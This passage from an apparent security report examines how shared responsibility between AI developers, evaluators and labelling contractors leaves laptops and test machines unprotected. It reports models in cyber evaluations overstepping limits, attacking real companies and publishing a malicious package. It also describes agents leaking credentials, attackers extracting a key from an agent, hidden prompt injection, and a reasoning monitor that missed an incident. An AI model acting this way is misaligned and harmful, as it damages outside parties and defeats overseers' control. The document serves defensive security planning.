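| Enrol it in management software | Nobody | Not required, because the isolated browser works without it |
| Encrypt it | Worker | Worker |
| Patch the operating system | Worker | Worker, within 14 days |
| Patch applications | Nobody | Worker, within 14 days |
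| Run EDR | Nobody | Not required on the laptop; the developer accepts the risk in writing |
| Read alerts | Nobody | Worker, who passes antivirus alerts to the firm |
| Isolate it | Nobody | Developer, by blocking the device from the page |
| Keep logs | Developer | Developer |
| Revoke access | Developer and firm | Developer, within an hour of the firm's notice |
| Wipe it | Nobody | Not required, because the worker stores no data on it |
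| Report an incident | Firm and worker | Firm; the worker tells the firm |

Under the typical contract, six duties have no owner, four have one owner, and two have two owners. Five of the six unowned duties have no owner because the laptop lacks management software or EDR. Without management software, nobody can wipe the laptop remotely, and without EDR, nobody receives its alerts or can cut the laptop off from the network. Listing the firm as the owner of all five would fill in the matrix, but the software would still be missing. The sixth duty, patching applications, was overlooked, and one sentence in the contract can assign it.

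Closing accounts and reporting incidents each have two owners, but shared ownership does more harm when closing accounts. If a labeller leaves on a Friday, the developer may wait for the firm to remove the account while the firm assumes the developer does this automatically, and the account is still open on Monday. It helps if both companies can close an account, since either may notice a problem first, but only one should be answerable for making sure it happens. Duplicate incident reports do less harm, though the firm should still be answerable for telling the developer on time.

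"Not required" is a valid entry in a responsibility matrix if somebody has decided on it and recorded why. In the clearer division, nobody runs EDR on the laptop, so malware could record the labeller's screen for months. The developer may reasonably accept this risk for a worker who sees one item at a time, but should not accept it for an evaluator who works with an unreleased model.

The evaluation firm's matrix would look very different. If the developer lends it the 20 laptops, the developer can perform almost all of the twelve duties, and the evaluators mainly have to report lost laptops and suspected infections. The staffing agency's 150 labellers also need their own matrix, because the labelling firm cannot check their devices directly and the agency would approve them instead.

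### When the named owner cannot act

A responsibility matrix can settle whom to call, who pays for the work and which company has broken the contract. It can also stop two companies from each assuming the other has done a task. It cannot give the task's owner the tools, information, authority or time to do it.

Under the typical contract, for example, the firm approves each laptop but cannot see its settings. It would probably send the worker a form with a box beside "My disk is encrypted". If a worker misunderstands the question and ticks the box, the firm approves the laptop, and the matrix is correct even though the disk is not encrypted. The clearer division works only if the firm looks at the settings, for instance on a video call.

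The party responsible for a security task may have the tool for it but lack permission to use it. For personal laptops, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends a selective wipe, which deletes the company's data and leaves private photos alone. This requires software that separates the two, which the worker must agree to install. If the worker refuses, the firm can't perform the selective wipe, even if it has been made responsible for wiping the laptop.

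Even an owner with the right tool and full authority cannot wipe a stolen laptop while the thief keeps it offline. Cloud Security Alliance guidance for orchestrated service providers recommends sending the wipe command anyway, so that it runs if the laptop reconnects, and marking the device as compromised so that the company's network will quarantine it. The guidance for AI customers adds that if no confirmation arrives, the company should assume the worst and watch the user's accounts for misuse. The matrix therefore needs an owner for the next step as well as for the wipe. It should also name a deputy, because laptops can be lost outside working hours.

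Incentives are harder to fix. The labelling firm bears little of the loss if somebody steals the developer's training data, so it may do the checks on time but badly. If the developer pays for the checks separately, the firm has less reason to rush them.

The developer can find many of these problems by rehearsing. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends practising remote wipes on spare devices and sharing how often they work and how long they take. The developer can test other duties the same way. For example, it could set up a spare laptop with a labeller's account, report it stolen on a Saturday night, and see how long somebody takes to close the account. If the person named in the matrix doesn't have permission to close it, the developer can then fix that.

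## Where shared responsibility leaves endpoints unprotected

Even a company that owns everything it uses can follow the main security standards and still leave parts of an AI system exposed. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and other frameworks with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. The foundation concludes that the standards work well for ordinary IT but were not designed for AI training.

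The foundation lists checkpoints as one gap. These are copies of a half-trained model that a training run saves so that it can restart after a failure. A checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and the standards do too little to control who can open or alter it. Another gap is the management network, which administrators use to control the machines' hardware and firmware. An intruder there could spread across the whole cluster. The foundation adds that tools for inspecting office traffic may not handle the volume of data inside a training cluster, and that companies lack shared names for events such as the theft of weights. It recommends writing an overlay on SP 800-53's high baseline and guarding checkpoint storage and the management network especially closely.

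A researcher may copy a checkpoint to a laptop, and an administrator may reach the management network from one, so both matter for laptop security. However, the analysis assumes a data centre with one owner and one tenant, and the foundation acknowledges that other forms of ownership complicate the problem. When several companies share the work, at least seven more gaps can open between them.

Most of the evidence for these gaps comes from incidents in 2026, few of which are known to have begun on a laptop. Some involved rented servers or test machines, and others involved a misused login. In the clearest case of infected staff laptops, the TanStack attack on OpenAI, OpenAI alone managed the devices. The incidents therefore show how shared duties fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens on laptops.

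### Devices outside every certificate's scope

Each company chooses a certification scope that suits its own business, and nobody has to ensure that the scopes together leave no gaps. Suppose the developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers its public chatbot and the 1,500 employees who run it. The evaluation firm's certificate covers its 20 laptops, and the labelling firm's covers only its head office. All three certificates can be accurate even though none covers 900 of the 2,420 laptops, or 37 per cent. These are the 400 labellers' laptops and 500 of the developer's, probably including those of researchers who can download model weights.

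METR, a non-profit that tests models for several AI developers, had a key stolen from a machine of this kind in March 2026. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server also held METR's key to a developer's public models. The researcher had put a Google login in front of the server, but a fault in an AI-written app silently disabled it and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key, got it, and spent three weeks using credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given METR for free. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR found no sign that the attacker got anything beyond the key.

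The machine was a rented server, but it counts as an endpoint because the software on it acted for a person. METR was responsible for applying the relevant control, AC-20 on external systems, because METR decides where its staff may keep its credentials. METR has a SOC 2 type 1 report, but an auditor would probably have missed the server. Even a type 2 auditor working from METR's inventory would have had no reason to look for a researcher's private machine.

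METR has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials or data on outside devices, and now reviews the security of apps before researchers put them online. A developer could go further and put any machine with a working key in scope, whoever pays for it. It could also issue keys that expire within hours and work only from listed addresses, so a forgotten copy would soon be useless. But no rule would help the developer find a machine that nobody reports. Restricting addresses also fails if the attacker works from an approved machine, and METR's attacker had set up lasting access to the server.

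### Two administrators, or none

If two companies manage the same laptop, their software can conflict. For instance, the evaluation firm's malware protection might treat the developer's EDR as a threat and block it. The firm's console would then show a healthy laptop, while the developer's would show one that had stopped reporting. At least one company can see that problem, but there may be no sign of trouble if each company thinks the other has configured the device.

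Shared responsibility left endpoints unprotected in the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, although these endpoints were test machines rather than staff laptops. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that neither company knew this until July. In one test, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January, so the problem had existed for about six months before anyone noticed.

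Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the set-up. It now thinks the models also acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that their targets were real, but it still believes isolated machines would have prevented the incidents.

SP 800-53 addresses this fault in SC-7(5), which requires an organisation to block network traffic by default and allow only the exceptions it has chosen. The nearest ISO control is A.8.22, on separating networks. Irregular ran the machines, so it was responsible for the setting, but a customer that applies SA-9 or A.5.22 also has to monitor its supplier. An auditor would have found the fault within a minute by trying to open a web page from a test machine, but probably not by reading the documents, which are likely to have described a sealed environment.

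Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that the firm corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The same-day correction suggests that the problem was easy to fix once someone checked for it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company now asks of every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Partners should:

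- verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed;
- keep the keys to the model outside it;
- have the model look for a way out, under close human supervision;
- monitor each run as it happens, and end any run that breaks the rules.

For a shared laptop, the equivalent is to name one administrator and have the other company test the important settings when the laptop changes hands. The tester should not be the person who configured the laptop, because that person may repeat the same wrong assumption. A test is out of date once somebody changes a setting, and a company can forget to include its suppliers. Anthropic began a company-wide security drive in April and admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

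### Alerts at one company and the power to act at another

Suppose EDR on one of the evaluation firm's laptops raises an alert at 2 a.m. The firm can cut the laptop off from the network, but its night staff hesitate to interrupt a client's test. The developer could block the evaluator's account immediately, but nobody has told it about the alert. Both companies have followed their own procedures, yet the intruder can keep using the laptop and the account until morning.

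In the summer of 2026, news of problems in model testing took days to pass between organisations. The dates in the table come from Anthropic and from a statement by OpenAI (2026):

| Problem | First sign | Who else needed to know | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection in Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | Anthropic, 23 July | Irregular, told on 27 July | 4 days |
| The same fault in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models | Anthropic, 23 July | OpenAI, told by Irregular on 29 July | 6 days |
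| Models that exceeded their limits in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute, 28 July | OpenAI, told on 3 August | 6 days |

Some delays mattered more than others. The UK institute had deliberately given the models internet access, but the models used it for actions the institute had not approved. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and its staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. Because the institute could detect and stop the activity itself, OpenAI's late notice probably did little harm. Anthropic could also act alone, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it saw the first signs.

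The theft of METR's key is an example of what can happen when the information is split. The model developer's servers handled every request made with the key, but only METR knew which tests it was running. METR explains that its staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages, and that its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit usage limits. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The attacker used an average of about $29,000 in credits a day, and no one stopped the attacker for three weeks.

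Under IR-6(3), an organisation must share information about an incident with others in its supply chain, but the control sets no deadline. A.5.24 requires each company to plan how it will manage incidents, but an auditor could approve two companies' plans without noticing that neither contains the other's emergency number. A joint exercise would quickly reveal the omission.

The contract can state which alerts a supplier must pass on, to whom and how fast. It should also let each company act on suspicion alone to cut off whatever it controls, without asking permission or paying compensation for a false alarm. The evaluation firm would isolate the laptop and the developer would block the account. If both companies' login systems support shared compliance signals, part of this can happen automatically.

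A supplier with several clients will sometimes hesitate to share an alert because the details could reveal one client's unreleased model to a competitor. But Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers, so confidentiality need not prevent a warning. Too many warnings are also a problem, since a client that receives 50 false alarms may ignore the next warning.

A contract between a developer and its supplier does not help an outsider that neither party knows about. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

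### Subcontractors and other clients the developer cannot see

A developer knows its own suppliers but often doesn't know the companies that supply them, such as the agency that employs 150 of the hypothetical labelling firm's workers. It also may not know who else uses its suppliers.

The Claude Mythos Preview leak is one example. It involved a misused contractor login and details from the Mercor breach. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written summary, also traces the access to a third-party contractor, but nobody has established that a device failed.

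The contractor was responsible for its staff's conduct (PS-7), while Anthropic decided which accounts could access the model (AC-2). An auditor at the contractor might have seen a signed security policy and a proper account for each person. The misuse would more likely have appeared in Anthropic's logs, as a login from an unfamiliar device or simultaneous logins from two places. Neither company's audit would have covered what had leaked from Mercor.

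In Mercor's case, the weak point was the compromised LiteLLM tool. Mercor was responsible for checking its software supply chain, under a control such as A.5.21. But an auditor who visited before the attack would have seen a widely used tool with nothing wrong with it. Flow-down would not have helped much either, because people who publish free software don't usually sign contracts with its users.

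Shared suppliers create another blind spot. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular has linked the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google to the same issue. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told the developers in late July, but they made their public announcements over a span of seven weeks. Constantin sees this as more about managing a supplier than about four companies separately losing control of their models. That seems right about the common cause, although Anthropic's later findings show that the models' own behaviour also mattered.

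Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, according to 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. In early August, a spokesperson for Irregular would not tell Martin whether other clients had the same problem. A developer considering hiring the firm that month could not have learned from public sources that Google was affected. It might have had few alternatives, because only a few organisations can do this kind of testing.

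The most practical remedy is to give every outside worker, including subcontractors' staff, a personal account in the developer's own login system. The developer then sees each person who connects, even if it doesn't know every company in the chain. The contract can also require suppliers to name their subcontractors and report any incident at another client that has the same cause.

A name on a list doesn't show the state of anyone's laptop, and someone other than the owner may be using a personal account. Labelling firms may also refuse to name their agencies, because the developer could then hire them directly.

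### Yearly evidence for a state that changes hourly

A laptop can lose its EDR an hour after the auditor leaves. Sampling can miss a faulty device, and timing can hide a fault even if the auditor checks every device. If checks take place every T days and a fault lasts d days, the chance that at least one check falls within the fault is

d / T

or 100 per cent if the fault lasts at least as long as the interval. The formula assumes that the fault starts at a random time and that each check finds any fault that exists. The durations below roughly match faults from 2026:

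| Duration of the fault | Similar case | Yearly check | Quarterly check | Weekly check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | METR's open server | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 21 days | Misuse of METR's key | 6 per cent | 23 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 180 days | Open connection in Irregular's tests | 49 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

A yearly inspection is reasonable for slow problems but almost useless for brief ones. A type 2 auditor does better by reviewing the whole year's records, provided someone kept the relevant ones.

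At the time of the TanStack attack, OpenAI was still phasing in the setting that its two infected laptops lacked. OpenAI alone was responsible for the relevant control, CM-6 (configuration settings). An export from the management console would probably have shown which laptops still lacked the setting. But phased rollouts are normal, so an auditor who visited the week before the attack might well have recorded no fault.

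A contract can apply the idea behind SP 800-53's continuous monitoring control, CA-7, to a supplier. The evaluation firm could send the developer a daily list of its 20 laptops, with the encryption, patch and EDR status of each. The annual audit would then have the narrower and more useful purpose of confirming that the list is complete and matches the real laptops.

If each of the 20 laptops reported more often, such as every hour, the developer would receive 175,200 reports a year, nearly all of them normal, and would need software to read them and pass on only the exceptions. A normal report shows only that the listed settings are in place, so malware that changes none of them can sit on a laptop for months while every report stays normal.

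### Legal limits on monitoring personal devices

Attackers can steal credentials from personal devices as well as company-owned ones. In September 2026, the news site The Record reported on a breach of Florida's motor vehicle data, which the state tied to credentials stolen from an officer's personal device. The case did not involve AI development, but a labeller's login could be stolen in the same way.

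An employer can monitor its own laptop fairly closely if it tells the user. On a worker's own machine, the same software could record private messages, medical searches and work for other clients. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Consent does not easily solve the problem, because a labeller who would lose the work by refusing is hardly free to refuse. German works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees, but many labellers are freelancers and have no works council to represent them.

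The conflict is sharpest after an incident. When METR discovered the theft of its key, it made a full copy of the researcher's laptop and then wiped the laptop. This was a sensible way to preserve evidence and remove any malware. If a labelling firm did the same to a worker's personal laptop, it would copy and then delete the worker's private files, such as family photos.

AC-20(3) lets the developer restrict devices it does not own, but A.5.34 requires a company to protect personal information. The developer owns the training data, the worker owns the laptop, and the labelling firm has a contract with both. An auditor has no more right than the developer to inspect the laptop, and may even decide that monitoring it is itself a fault. A company can also face a court challenge over monitoring, as in the Mercor lawsuit.

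The developer can avoid much of the conflict by needing less from the laptop, for example by combining the isolated browser with the short settings checks in the labelling contract. The contract should also set out what happens after a suspected infection. For instance, it could let the worker choose between having an independent examiner inspect the laptop and continuing on a loaned one.

If the worker refuses the examination, nobody may ever find out what the malware recorded. If the worker rated 200 items a day and the infection could have begun 60 working days earlier, the developer would have to treat all 12,000 items as stolen, even if the malware had recorded none of them.

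### AI agents that act with the user's rights

An AI agent on a laptop can usually open whatever its user can open. The laptop passes its posture check, the login is genuine, and the logs record the user's name. But the agent works much faster than a person, connects to outside services, and may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or a file.

The most serious reported case involves a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use and that holds controlled unclassified information. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED report based on unnamed sources. An Accenture contractor reportedly used a personal account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it the system's login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The agent ran on the network for two months with administrator rights.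 It appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that NIST had flagged as high risk.

Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations "to be without merit", and the Pentagon does not comment on its networks. The reported fault is that someone gave an agent a login, and nobody has established that a laptop failed. 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that experts worry about code moving from this network to classified ones, where a hidden flaw could do more damage. There is no evidence that this happened.

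If this account of events is accurate, several controls applied, including IA-2 on identifying users, AC-6 on least privilege and CM-7(5) on approved software. The Pentagon was responsible for these on its own network, while Accenture was responsible for supervising its contractor. A CMMC assessment of Accenture would probably have missed the agent, because CMMC examines a contractor's own systems and this system belonged to the government. An auditor of the Pentagon system would have seen a valid user account, so activity at three in the morning or faster than anyone can type might have been a better clue.

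Accenture's staff reportedly did not treat the matter as urgent or tell the government at first, although contractors must report an incident within 72 hours. People may not think of a helpful tool as an intruder, so the contract should state that an unapproved agent with a work login is a reportable incident.

Agents also handle credentials carelessly. METR's attacker got the key by asking an agent for it. In the UK institute's tests, OpenAI's model found and reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. These incidents involved a rented server and test machines, but an agent on an engineer's laptop has access to the same kinds of secrets.

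A developer can give each agent its own identity, with fewer rights than the engineer and short-lived credentials. It can block connections to all but a short list of outside sites, as Anthropic now does by default on its computing clusters. It can also monitor what agents do, and blocking an action as it happens is safer than reviewing the agent's explanation later. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents in Irregular's tests, the new ones that block actions reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as a simulation.

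All this works only for agents the developer knows about. Anthropic responded to WIRED by citing its usage policy, which forbids bypassing logins, endpoint protection or monitoring without permission. But a policy cannot stop a contractor from pasting a password into a personal account. Tying each login to a key in the laptop's hardware would keep out an agent running elsewhere. An agent on the same laptop would still get in, because it works inside a session already authenticated with the key.
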